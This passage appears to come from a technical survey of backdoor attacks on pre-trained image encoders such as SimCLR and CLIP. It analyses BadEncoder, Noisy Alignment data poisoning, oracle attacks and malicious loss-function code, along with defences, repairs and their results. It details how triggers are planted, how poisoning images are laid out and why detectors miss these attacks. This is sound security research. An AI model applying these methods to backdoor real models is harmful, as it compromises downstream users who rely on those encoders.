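A small invented example shows why this procedure leads to a backdoor. Suppose the shadow dataset contains only a dog and a ship, and the reference image shows a truck. In the clean encoder, the dog's similarity to the truck is 0.1 and the ship's is 0.3, and pasting the trigger on them changes neither number. Both weights are 1. The clean encoder and three altered versions would then have these losses:

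| Encoder | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.20 |
| Backdoored | −0.97 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −2.94 |
| Gives every image the truck's old vector | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −2.20 |
| Moves the truck and the triggered images to a new place | −0.97 | −0.30 | −0.98 | −2.25 |

The backdoored encoder has by far the lowest total loss. It does slightly worse on L₁ and L₂ but much better on L₀. It can do well on all three because dog images with and without the trigger are different inputs, so the encoder can learn to give them different features.

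The last two rows are shortcuts that the full objective discourages. In the first, every image has the truck's old vector, so triggered images match the truck perfectly, but the encoder is useless for anything else. Without L₂, this encoder would score −2.00 and beat the backdoored encoder's −1.96. In the second, the truck and the triggered images move together to a new part of the feature space, where a classifier may no longer label them as trucks. Without L₁, this encoder would tie with the backdoored one at −1.95.

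BadEncoder uses the same similarity measure as SimCLR, but it isn't a form of contrastive training because its objective has no negative pairs to push different images apart. Instead, L₂ prevents the features from collapsing by tying them to those of the clean encoder. The attack begins after contrastive training ends, so the attacker doesn't need the projection head or the original training code, and the method is the same whether the encoder came from SimCLR or CLIP. BadEncoder therefore modifies the encoder's weights directly, and *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024), a paper on repairing backdoored encoders, distinguishes it on this basis from attacks that poison the pre-training data.

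### Results on small encoders

Jia and colleagues used SimCLR to pre-train one encoder on CIFAR10 and another on STL10, then attacked three downstream tasks through each encoder. The trigger was a white 10×10-pixel square in the bottom right corner. It covered about a tenth of each 32×32-pixel image and was plainly visible. The shadow dataset contained 50,000 pre-training images, and each attack used one reference image from the internet.

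With the CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 as the downstream task, the classifier labelled 99.73% of triggered images as trucks, the target class, compared with 10.38% when the encoder was clean. Across the six combinations of encoder and task, the attack succeeded between 95.04% and 99.73% of the time. Jia and colleagues also found that the feature vectors of triggered images were much more similar to that of the reference image in the backdoored encoder than in the clean one.

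These success rates include triggered images that already show the target class. Liu and colleagues reran the STL10 attack without those images and got a success rate of 99.82%. Only 0.10% of the triggered images received their correct label. Gong worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

Clean accuracy on STL10 was 76.14% with the clean encoder and 76.18% with the backdoored one, and in most other cases the difference was under one percentage point. The exception was SVHN, the house-number dataset, where accuracy rose from 58.50% to 69.32% with the CIFAR10 encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning happened to improve the encoder's features for these images, many of which contain distracting digits beside the one to be read. The improvement was almost as large when the attack targeted traffic signs or STL10, so it depended little on the choice of target,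 which fits their explanation.

A single encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues gave airplanes, horses and trucks in STL10 their own triggers, which differed in colour and position, and all three attacks succeeded at least 99.73% of the time. They also attacked three downstream tasks at once through one encoder. The attacks succeeded 93.35% of the time for traffic signs and 100% for STL10 and SVHN, while clean accuracy on STL10 fell by less than half a percentage point.

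To test the attack when the republisher lacks the pre-training data, Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food as the shadow dataset for the CIFAR10 encoder, which had been pre-trained only on images of animals and vehicles. The table compares this shadow dataset with one made of 10,000 CIFAR10 images.

| Downstream task | Success with CIFAR10 shadow images | Success with food images |
|---|---|---|
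| STL10 | 99.55% | 98.15% |
| Traffic signs | 98.19% | 93.27% |
| SVHN | 98.30% | 84.80% |

The food images worked almost as well for STL10 but noticeably less well for SVHN, where the success rate was still more than twice the baseline of 37.53%. The content of the shadow images seems to matter less than might be expected because the attack never uses their labels. It needs varied backgrounds, which food photographs supply, to train the encoder to respond to the white square regardless of what else is in the image.

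The required trigger size depended on both the encoder and the task. With the CIFAR10 encoder, a square 3 pixels wide was enough for SVHN, while STL10 needed 5 pixels and traffic signs needed 10. With the STL10 encoder, 3 pixels were enough for traffic signs.

### What each loss term contributes

Jia and colleagues repeated the STL10 attack with one loss term missing each time.

| Term removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
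|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| L₀ | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| L₁ | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| L₂ | 9.09% | 50.08% |

Without L₀, nothing links the trigger to the reference image, and the success rate falls to about the level of a clean encoder. Removing L₁ only weakens the attack. L₂ probably compensates in part because CIFAR10 contains trucks, so keeping the features of the shadow images in place also limits how far the reference truck's features can move.

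Removing L₂, the term meant to protect clean accuracy, lowered that accuracy by about 26 points. More surprisingly, the attack also stopped working. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference image as a truck, so triggered images could resemble it as closely as before and still not be classified as trucks. An attacker therefore has a practical reason to preserve the encoder's ordinary performance, apart from avoiding suspicion.

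Too much weight on L₂ also hurts the attack. The success rate began to fall once λ₂ rose above about 1, but it stayed steady with λ₁ as high as 10. Jia and colleagues' explanation is that L₁ restricts the features of one reference image, while L₂ restricts those of the whole shadow dataset and so leaves the encoder less freedom to change.

### When the classifier misreads the reference image

BadEncoder can only produce the label that the downstream classifier gives the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet. The first gave the 99.73% success rate above, but the second gave 11.64% and the third 0.23%. The classifier had mislabeled both of those trucks. When the attack used all three photographs, it succeeded 99.24% of the time, and Jia and colleagues conclude that one correctly classified reference image is enough.

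The 0.23% result suggests that the trigger made the classifier put almost every image, including the trucks, in whatever class it had assigned to the reference image. An inactive trigger would have left the rate near the 10.38% baseline. In that case the backdoor worked but pointed to the wrong label. The attacker would have failed to get the label they wanted, but a white square could still disable the victim's classifier.

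A similar problem may explain a failed replication. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, ran the official BadEncoder code and reproduced the main STL10 result, with a success rate of 99.8%. But when they pre-trained the encoder on STL10 and used CIFAR10 as the downstream task, the rate was 0.2%, compared with the 98.51% that Jia and colleagues had reported. Sha and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't stable across datasets. However, their 0.2% is close to the result for the misread truck. If the backdoor had failed to form, about a tenth of the images would still have been classified as the target class.

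An attacker can lower this risk by using several reference images, or by training a test classifier on public labelled data. The attacker still can't be certain how the victim's classifier will label a reference image.

### Encoders released by Google and OpenAI

Jia and colleagues then attacked copies of two published encoders, a SimCLR encoder that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet and the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. They used 1% of ImageNet's training images as the shadow dataset for Google's encoder. CLIP's training pairs weren't available, so they used CIFAR10's training images for that encoder. The trigger was again a white square, now 50 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, covering about 5% of the picture.

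With CLIP, they tested zero-shot classifiers as well as classifiers trained on labelled feature vectors.

| Encoder and classifier | Downstream task | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | Success with clean encoder | Success after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained | STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
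| Google, trained | SVHN | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained | STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained | SVHN | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

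The attack succeeded almost every time on both encoders. In the zero-shot tests, Jia and colleagues altered the image encoder but not the text encoder. This was enough because a photograph of a stop sign already has a feature vector close to that of the sentence describing one. The altered encoder gives triggered images feature vectors close to the photograph's, so they also match the sentence.

Leaving the text encoder unchanged makes clean accuracy harder to preserve. A classifier trained on the altered feature vectors can adjust to small shifts in them, but a zero-shot classifier compares the altered image vectors with unchanged sentence vectors, so a shift can change its predictions directly. Jia and colleagues give this as a reason for including L₂. Even with L₂, zero-shot accuracy on STL10 fell from 94.60% to 92.80%, the largest drop in the table, while the trained STL10 classifier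 lost only 0.4 points. Someone who checks the encoder against published figures could notice the 1.8-point drop, but could easily attribute it to a different choice of sentences.

The zero-shot result for SVHN is weak evidence despite its 100% success rate. CLIP classified only 11.73% of the clean digits correctly, hardly better than random guessing among ten digits. Even with the clean encoder, it labelled more than half of the triggered images as zero, the target class. STL10 is a fairer test because CLIP performed well on it and, with the clean encoder, assigned only a tenth of the triggered images to the target class.

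The attack did not change the files that Google and OpenAI distribute. It affects only customers who get an encoder from an untrusted source, so someone who downloads CLIP from OpenAI and trusts OpenAI is not at risk from it.

### Fine-tuning and repair after the attack

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the downstream developer trains a classifier on the feature vectors and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Many developers fine-tune the encoder together with the classifier, because this often gives better accuracy. When Sha and colleagues did this with the backdoored CIFAR10 encoder, the attack's success rate on STL10 fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one pass through the training data, close to the rate for a clean encoder. They describe fine-tuning as a free defence because these developers would do it anyway.

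*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tentatively suggests that training downstream models on deliberately perturbed images purifies the parameters on which the backdoor depends. This explanation comes from the paper's own tests on encoders in the BadEncoder repository. BadEncoder's objective has no term for later changes to the weights, so it does not protect the backdoor against them.

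Not every user can defend against a backdoor by fine-tuning the encoder. Zero-shot users have no training step, and customers who use an encoder through a cloud service may receive only its feature vectors. Newer attacks are also designed to survive fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active after a victim fine-tunes the whole model on clean data.

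Liu and colleagues developed a repair for cases where a user has already caught one triggered image. The user sends the provider that image and a correctly classified image of the same class. The provider covers different parts of the triggered image in turn to find which pixels make its feature vector differ most from the other image's, and treats those pixels as the trigger. Fine-tuning then pursues three goals:

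- The two reported images should have similar feature vectors.
- Pasting the recovered trigger onto a clean image should barely change that image's feature vector.
- Clean images should keep the feature vectors they had before the repair.

This repair is close to BadEncoder in reverse, and it requires similar access: the weights and a set of unlabelled images. On STL10, it lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.82% to 2.39% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.10% to 73.38%, compared with a clean accuracy of 76.59%. On CLIP with STL10, the success rate fell from 99.92% to 0.42%. The basic method assumes that the trigger always appears in the same place. When Liu and colleagues tested it on a backdoor whose trigger could appear anywhere, the success rate was still 41.43% after the repair. A version that pasted the recovered trigger at random positions lowered it to 3.50%.

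They also tried repairing only the downstream classifier. Retraining it on its own labelled data plus the caught image reduced the attack's success rate to 0.44%, but the classifier still mislabelled most triggered images, now as classes other than truck. It labelled only 11.14% of them correctly, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

The encoder had made the triggered images so similar that the classifier could no longer distinguish most of them. Some information about their original content survived. When Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier on many correctly labeled images carrying the exact trigger, its accuracy on triggered images reached 58.91%. This was still well below the result of repairing the encoder, and a real defender would seldom know the exact trigger.

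### The defences tested in 2021

Jia and colleagues tested three existing defences, all designed for classifiers or for patches on images. None of them provided adequate protection.

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the change may be a hidden trigger. The method summarises the comparison in an anomaly index and reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2. For classifiers built on the backdoored CIFAR10 encoder, the index was 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for SVHN and 1.251 for STL10, so Neural Cleanse missed all three. The size of the trigger may have contributed to these failures, since a white square covering a tenth of the picture is not an unusually small change.

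PatchGuard is instead designed to limit the influence of any patch, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. It uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small region of the image, then masks suspicious features. For a given patch size, it can calculate a certified accuracy, the share of test images it is guaranteed to classify correctly whatever the patch looks like.

PatchGuard's certified accuracy against BadEncoder was 0 on all three tasks, meaning that it could not guarantee a correct classification for any test image. In practice it did weaken the attack, lowering its success rate to 56.34% for traffic signs, 59.89% for SVHN and 46.46% for STL10, but these rates are still far too high for a defence that someone would rely on. Jia and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic because it allows for a different worst-case patch on every image, whereas a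 backdoor attacker uses the same patch each time.

MNTD trains a second model, called a meta-classifier, to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers on STL10 as examples for the meta-classifier, then tested it on ten classifiers built on a clean encoder and ten built on a backdoored one. All 50 meta-classifiers they trained had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD failed because BadEncoder doesn't tamper with the training of the downstream classifier. The backdoors in the example classifiers were planted during classifier training, so the meta-classifier was trained on a different kind of backdoor.

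They then adapted MNTD to inspect encoders directly, which removed that mismatch. They assumed a defender who has 2% of the pre-training data, trains 200 clean encoders on it, and uses BadEncoder to make a backdoored copy of each. The detector's average accuracy on the test encoders was only 0.52. Two per cent of CIFAR10 is 1,000 images, so the defender's encoders may have been too poor to resemble encoders trained on all 50,000.

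The test was also very small, with three clean and three backdoored encoders, and accuracy varied widely between meta-classifiers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more practice encoders might have helped, since MNTD's developers had tried up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored examples. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-Trained Encoders* later introduced DECREE, the first detector built to work on encoders without labels or a downstream classifier. Huang and colleagues describe newer attacks, such as Drupe, that make the features of triggered and clean images harder to tell apart.

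## The same attack with and without control of contrastive training

The BadEncoder and data-poisoning results come from experiments with different triggers, datasets and target classes, so we can't tell from them how much an attacker gains by controlling the training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks with and without that control on the same datasets and training methods. The researchers call the attack with control an oracle attack and treat its success rate as the upper bound for data poisoning. Their poisoning attack, Noisy Alignment, is designed to get the same effect just by adding images to the training data.

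### Planting the backdoor during pre-training

The oracle attack adds one term to the ordinary contrastive loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x_s,\,x_r}\left[1-\cos\big(f(x_s\oplus e),\, f(x_r)\big)\right]$$

Here f is the encoder, θ its weights, and x an ordinary pre-training image. As before, x_s ⊕ e is a shadow image with the trigger e pasted onto it, and x_r is a reference image of the target class. The added term is 0 when the two feature vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Minimising the sum teaches the encoder ordinary features and the backdoor at the same time.

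Chen and colleagues present this objective as a simplified form of BadEncoder's. Both use essentially the same term to tie triggered images to the reference image, but BadEncoder fine-tunes an already trained encoder and has no contrastive loss. The objective above is for an attacker who controls the original training run.

A variant called oracle poisoning drops the special term and uses the contrastive loss for both jobs:

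$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x_s,\,x_r}\left[\mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f(T_1(x_s\oplus e)),\, f(T_2(x_r))\big)\right]$$

The attacker applies random augmentations T₁ and T₂ to a triggered shadow image and a reference image, then gives them to the training code as two views of the same picture. The loss formula stays the same, and only the list of positive pairs changes. If the attacker pairs an image of a panda with a patch and an ordinary image of a dog, training makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for the two.

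An untampered augmentation routine never produces such a pair, because it makes both views from one stored image. The attacker has to form the pairs while the training code assembles its batches. Despite its name, oracle poisoning therefore compromises the training process, and the stored dataset can stay clean. This is why Chen and colleagues rule it out for an attacker who only contributes data.

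### Are alignment and compression two objectives?

To explain why control helps, Chen and colleagues split the feature vector of a triggered image into two parts. Let u be the reference image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and v the triggered image's. Then

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \alpha = v\cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

The part αu points towards the target. The remainder, v⊥, is perpendicular to it and holds the other features the encoder picked up from the image, such as those of a panda. Chen and colleagues conclude that the oracle attack both raises α, which they call alignment, and shrinks v⊥, which they call compression. They argue that earlier poisoning attacks only achieve alignment, so the classifier may still label a panda with a patch as a panda because the panda's features outweigh the trigger's.

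The formula doesn't support two separate objectives. When α is positive, dividing through by it gives

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_\perp\rVert}{\alpha}$$

so the loss depends only on the ratio r. Suppose α is 0.6 and v⊥ has length 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.60. Doubling α raises the similarity to 0.83, and so does halving v⊥. Multiplying both by ten leaves it at 0.60.

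Chen and colleagues also derive how the loss changes with each part, and interpret the result as pushing α towards infinity and v⊥ towards zero. But if only the length of v changes, the two effects cancel exactly, so the loss can only turn v towards u. If the vectors have length 1, as the paper assumes in its account of the feature space, then α² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1, so α can't rise without v⊥ shrinking, and alignment and compression describe the same change.

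The paper's other evidence comes from singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors spreads in different directions. If every triggered image had the same feature vector, only one singular value would be above zero. Chen and colleagues report that the vectors of triggered images collapse in the directions perpendicular to u under both oracle poisoning and Noisy Alignment.

The loss already predicts a collapse, because if two triggered images each have a similarity of 0.9 to the reference image, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. The singular values are still useful because they indicate that training produced the collapse on a real encoder, and that composite images alone can cause it. They can't show that compression is a separate cause of the attack's success, since any attack that maps all triggered images to one place would leave the same pattern.

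A simpler version of the explanation is correct, namely that the attacks put the trigger on different pictures during training. In SSL-Backdoor, Saha and colleagues paste it only onto pictures of the target class, so the encoder never has to match a triggered picture of another class with the target. The oracle attack puts the trigger on shadow images of many kinds and pulls them all towards the target, which teaches the encoder to ignore the rest of the picture. CorruptEncoder already does some of this, because it places its triggers in unrelated backgrounds.

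The downstream results fit this version. Besides the attack success rate, Chen and colleagues report how often the classifier still labels triggered images correctly. (They call this "backdoored accuracy", a term Jia and colleagues used for a different measure.) With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, this accuracy was 30.1% after SSL-Backdoor, 12.2% after Noisy Alignment and 2.4% after oracle poisoning. Under SSL-Backdoor, about half of the triggered images were not assigned to the target class, and the classifier labelled roughly three-fifths of those correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was 68%, so where the attack failed, the patch had little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

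Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they trained CLIP on 50,000 captioned images and gave the poisoned images captions describing the target class. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the trigger was on pictures of the target class, and 100% when it was on unrelated pictures. They used 250 poisoned pairs, which is 0.5% of the dataset, though they state 0.05%. Carlini and Terzis had used essentially the same method in 2021, putting triggers on varied pictures with target-class captions, so in this setting Noisy Alignment mostly confirms that the older method works well.

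Another of their CLIP experiments had the opposite result. When they fed poisoned images designed for image-only training directly into CLIP, SSL-Backdoor's images succeeded 99.9% of the time and Noisy Alignment's 91.3%. Any advantage from putting the trigger on unrelated pictures didn't appear in this experiment.

### Two pictures on one canvas

A data contributor can't designate two images as a positive pair, but can exploit random cropping to create one. Noisy Alignment joins a reference image and a triggered shadow image into a single picture and adds it to the dataset. The attack requires one crop to fall inside the shadow image and contain the whole trigger, and the other to fall inside the reference image. Training then treats the two crops as views of the same item, just as oracle poisoning would treat the two separate images.

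Chen and colleagues follow CorruptEncoder in choosing the layout that makes this outcome most likely. The two images should touch, because crops could otherwise fall in the gap between them. The trigger should be in the middle of the shadow image, where a crop is most likely to contain all of it. Their calculation also includes the probability that the two crops don't overlap, although crops that each lie inside their own image can't overlap.

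Even with the best layout, the attack depends on where the random crops fall. Suppose the crops are squares two-thirds as wide as each of the two images, and the trigger is a fifth as wide as each image. A crop placed at random on the joined picture then has a one in four chance of lying inside the shadow image, where it always contains the trigger, and the same chance of lying inside the reference image. Since either crop can take either role, about one pair in eight links the trigger to the target as intended. Most of the other pairs include a crop that straddles both images, and the rest have both crops in the same half. Under oracle poisoning, every malicious pair links the trigger to the target.

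The contributor needs shadow and reference images, but no knowledge of the victim's architecture, training method or settings. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of shadow, reference and poisoned images, about 650 of each for ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the attack stopped improving beyond roughly 200 shadow images and 1,000 reference images. BadEncoder could work with a single reference image.

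### The measured difference

Chen and colleagues pre-trained encoders with four methods and trained a linear classifier on each. They poisoned about 0.5% of ImageNet-100. They report the same rate for CIFAR-10, but the 2,500 images they added there are 5% of a 50,000-image dataset. CorruptEncoder+ is the improved version of CorruptEncoder, and "BLTO, adjusted" is explained below the tables.

Attack success rates on ImageNet-100:

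| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| BLTO, adjusted | 34.0% | 47.1% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Oracle poisoning | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
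| BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| CTRL | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| CTRL, victim not using blur | 40.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 81.1% |
| BLTO | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| BLTO, adjusted | 13.1% | 9.1% | 17.7% | 15.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
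| Oracle poisoning | 69.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| BadEncoder | 72.2% | 81.8% | 65.1% | 77.9% |

On ImageNet-100, the average over the four methods was 52% for SSL-Backdoor, 80% for Noisy Alignment and 97% for oracle poisoning. Noisy Alignment closed about three-fifths of the gap between a simple poisoning attack and one that controls training. The remaining gap varied widely by method, with none for SimSiam and 33 percentage points for SimCLR. Oracle poisoning stayed between 96% and 99% with all four methods, so on this dataset the attack was more reliable for an attacker who controlled training than for one who could only contribute data.

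The paper's main claim is that Noisy Alignment beats earlier poisoning attacks on ImageNet-100 by 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points. Both figures come from comparisons with SSL-Backdoor, the lower with BYOL and the higher with SimSiam. The range also depends on adjusting BLTO, whose unadjusted success rate with BYOL was 6.2 points higher than Noisy Alignment's.

The adjustment makes sense because BLTO's trigger looks enough like the target class to an encoder that it sometimes succeeds even without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that this happened 80% to 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the trigger works there largely as an adversarial perturbation. The adjusted figures appear to subtract the success rate on a clean encoder, which would put that rate at only about 9% to 31% on ImageNet-100. The adjusted figures therefore better measure what the poisoned images contributed. An attacker who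 only wants the wrong label would care about the unadjusted figure, and would have little need to poison the data on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 results don't fit the idea of an upper bound. Noisy Alignment beat both BadEncoder and oracle poisoning with MoCo v2, SimSiam and SimCLR. In principle, controlling the training can't be a disadvantage, since an operator could always add the same poisoned images. The "oracle" rates therefore reflect two particular attacks, and a determined operator could presumably do better. The oracle poisoning run with MoCo v2 also looks faulty, because its clean accuracy was 66.5%, while every poisoning attack on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2 left clean accuracy at 79% or more.

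BadEncoder is a questionable stand-in for training control because its attacker modifies an encoder's weights and republishes it, a threat model that *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) also adopts. The BadEncoder rows therefore compare data poisoning with weight modification. Oracle poisoning is the fairer test of control over pre-training.

BadEncoder's success rate also varies between papers by the same group. *DEFUSE*, a 2026 detection paper by Chen and colleagues, reports 84.1% for BadEncoder on an encoder trained with SimSiam, compared with 94.2% here. DRUPE, a later attack that also manipulates the encoder directly, reached 99.8% in those tests. BLTO, which needs only poisoned data, reached 87.2% before any adjustment for its effect on clean encoders. Choosing DRUPE instead of BadEncoder as the oracle would have made control look much more valuable.

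### How fixed the difference is

Some of the difference comes from choices that a data contributor can change. Chen and colleagues place the reference image at random to the left of the shadow image, to its right, above it or below it. With this mixture, Noisy Alignment succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. With any one of the four arrangements used throughout, it succeeded at least 98.0% of the time, slightly more often than oracle poisoning. They kept the mixture because they expect it to generalise better. The four arrangements are equivalent in their theory, so there is no obvious reason why mixing them should lower the success rate by 13 points.

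The attack's success also depended on the poisoning rate. It worked more than 50% of the time with 0.2% of the dataset poisoned, 84.8% with 0.5%, and about 95% with 1%. Trigger size had an even stronger effect. On a 224-pixel image, a patch 10 pixels wide almost never worked, one 30 pixels wide worked 53.4% of the time, and one 100 pixels wide worked 98.7% of the time.

In independent tests, Noisy Alignment came even closer to the oracle. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues measured near-perfect success rates with SimCLR and BYOL, for which Chen and colleagues had reported only 64.8% and 71.4%. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues got higher rates than Chen and colleagues with a fifth as many poisoned images, but they also trained their encoders for twice as long (600 epochs), which may account for part of the difference. If their figures are right, training control adds little to the success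 rate except with MoCo v2.

The two papers also disagree about the older attacks. Dai and colleagues found SSL-Backdoor near chance on ImageNet-100, where Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 34% to 70%. Chen and colleagues also tested the improved version of CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, which the re-evaluation of that attack had not done. It succeeded between 20.4% and 55.1% of the time, far above chance but well below the 96.2% originally reported. This is consistent with CIFAR-10 being an unusually hard setting for the attack, but it leaves much of the original result unexplained.

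Attack success can also fall during a single run. CorruptEncoder reached a success rate of 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs on ImageNet-100 and then often declined. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the pressure to spread images apart, which also motivated BLTO. They report success at the end of training, which is the right choice for a data contributor, who can't decide when the victim stops training. An operator could watch the success rate and release an earlier checkpoint.

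### Changing the crops

Noisy Alignment depends on crops small enough to fit inside half of a picture. Chen and colleagues used this dependence to build a defence against their own attack. This table shows the resulting classifier's clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Crops covering at least 80% of the image | 42.9% | 0.5% |
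| No random cropping | 36.1% | 0.9% |

A crop that covers 80% of a joined picture has to include parts of both images, so it can't separate the trigger from the reference image. The attack almost completely fails with crops this large, which is good evidence that it works through cropping as intended. Requiring such large crops is impractical as a defence for most purposes.

Using larger crops would probably do little against oracle poisoning, which Chen and colleagues did not test. In that attack, the attacker pairs two separate images directly, so larger crops would only make the trigger and the target object more likely to appear in full. A victim who changed the crops might lose 23 points of clean accuracy without removing the backdoor.

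Filtering the dataset is limited in the same way. PatchSearch looks for poisoned images in unlabelled data. When Chen and colleagues used it against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, about 30% of ImageNet-100, but caught fewer than half of the poisoned ones. The attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time. A better filter might do more against Noisy Alignment, but even a perfect one would find nothing in the stored dataset if the attacker builds the malicious pairs in memory during training.

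### Access, scale and the downstream task

The main comparison uses the same dataset for pre-training and the downstream task, which favors an attacker who only contributes data. When Chen and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 but used Noisy Alignment against other downstream tasks, its success rate fell to 77.1% for a different set of ImageNet classes, 59.0% for STL-10 and 42.9% for CIFAR-10. They give no oracle results for these tasks. BadEncoder's original experiments also used different datasets for the two stages and still succeeded at least 95% of the time, though with different triggers and encoders. Controlling the training may therefore give a larger advantage with published encoders, which are meant for downstream tasks that nobody knows in advance.

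The comparison also doesn't measure how much effort either kind of access would take. Adding 650 images to ImageNet-100 takes little work, but the same 0.5% of CLIP's 400 million training pairs would be two million. A smaller share might be enough in a larger dataset, as Carlini and Terzis found for captioned images, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset. An operator can generate malicious pairs from a fixed stock of shadow and reference images, however large the dataset is.

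However, far more people can post pictures online than can alter a laboratory's training run. The two attackers also leave different evidence. A contributor leaves hundreds of odd-looking files in the dataset, each showing two unrelated pictures side by side with a coloured patch on one of them, while an operator leaves changes in the code or the records of the run. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how likely an attacker is to get either kind of access or to be caught. Without those estimates, a laboratory can't decide from the success rates, 97% for the operator and 80% for the contributor, which attacker to worry about more.

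## Malicious training code: loss, augmentation and batch order

A code contributor, unlike an operator, has to write the attack before training starts and may never learn whether it worked. Three groups of researchers have shown that malicious code can still plant a backdoor while the stored dataset stays clean. One group changed the loss calculation, another the augmentation routine, and the third the sampler that picks the images for each batch.

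These experiments mainly used supervised classifiers, which learn directly from labelled images. They involved no separate downstream classifier, so the attack success rate and clean accuracy describe the trained model itself.

### Creating triggered images inside the loss calculation

The loss calculation is a convenient place for an attack because it already handles the model, the images and the labels. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found several loss calculations in each of three popular code repositories, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The automated tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Exact values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system.

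"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" calls its attacker "blind" because the attacker, who contributes code, knows only the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data. The malicious code can calculate gradients but cannot apply them, because the optimizer is a separate part of the program that the attacker does not modify. The code can only return a different loss value, which the optimizer then tries to lower.

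For each batch, the altered code does the following:

1. It calculates the ordinary loss, ℓ_m, on the victim's images and labels.
2. It pastes the trigger onto temporary copies of the images and gives the copies the target label.
3. It calculates a second loss, ℓ_b, on these copies.
4. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses.

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_b$$

### Why a blind attacker cannot fix the weights in advance

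The two tasks conflict because they require different labels for the same image. If a picture of a dog contains the trigger, the ordinary task requires the label "dog" and the backdoor task requires the attacker's class. The model never learns the backdoor if α₁ is too small, and it gets worse at the ordinary task if α₁ is too large. The right values depend on the data and the model, but a blind attacker can't tune them as the person running the training would, or change the code once the victim is running it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that even a well-chosen fixed pair of values may not give the best balance between conflicting tasks.

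Their code therefore works out the weights during training, with a technique called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). If g_m and g_b are the gradients of the two losses, MGDA solves

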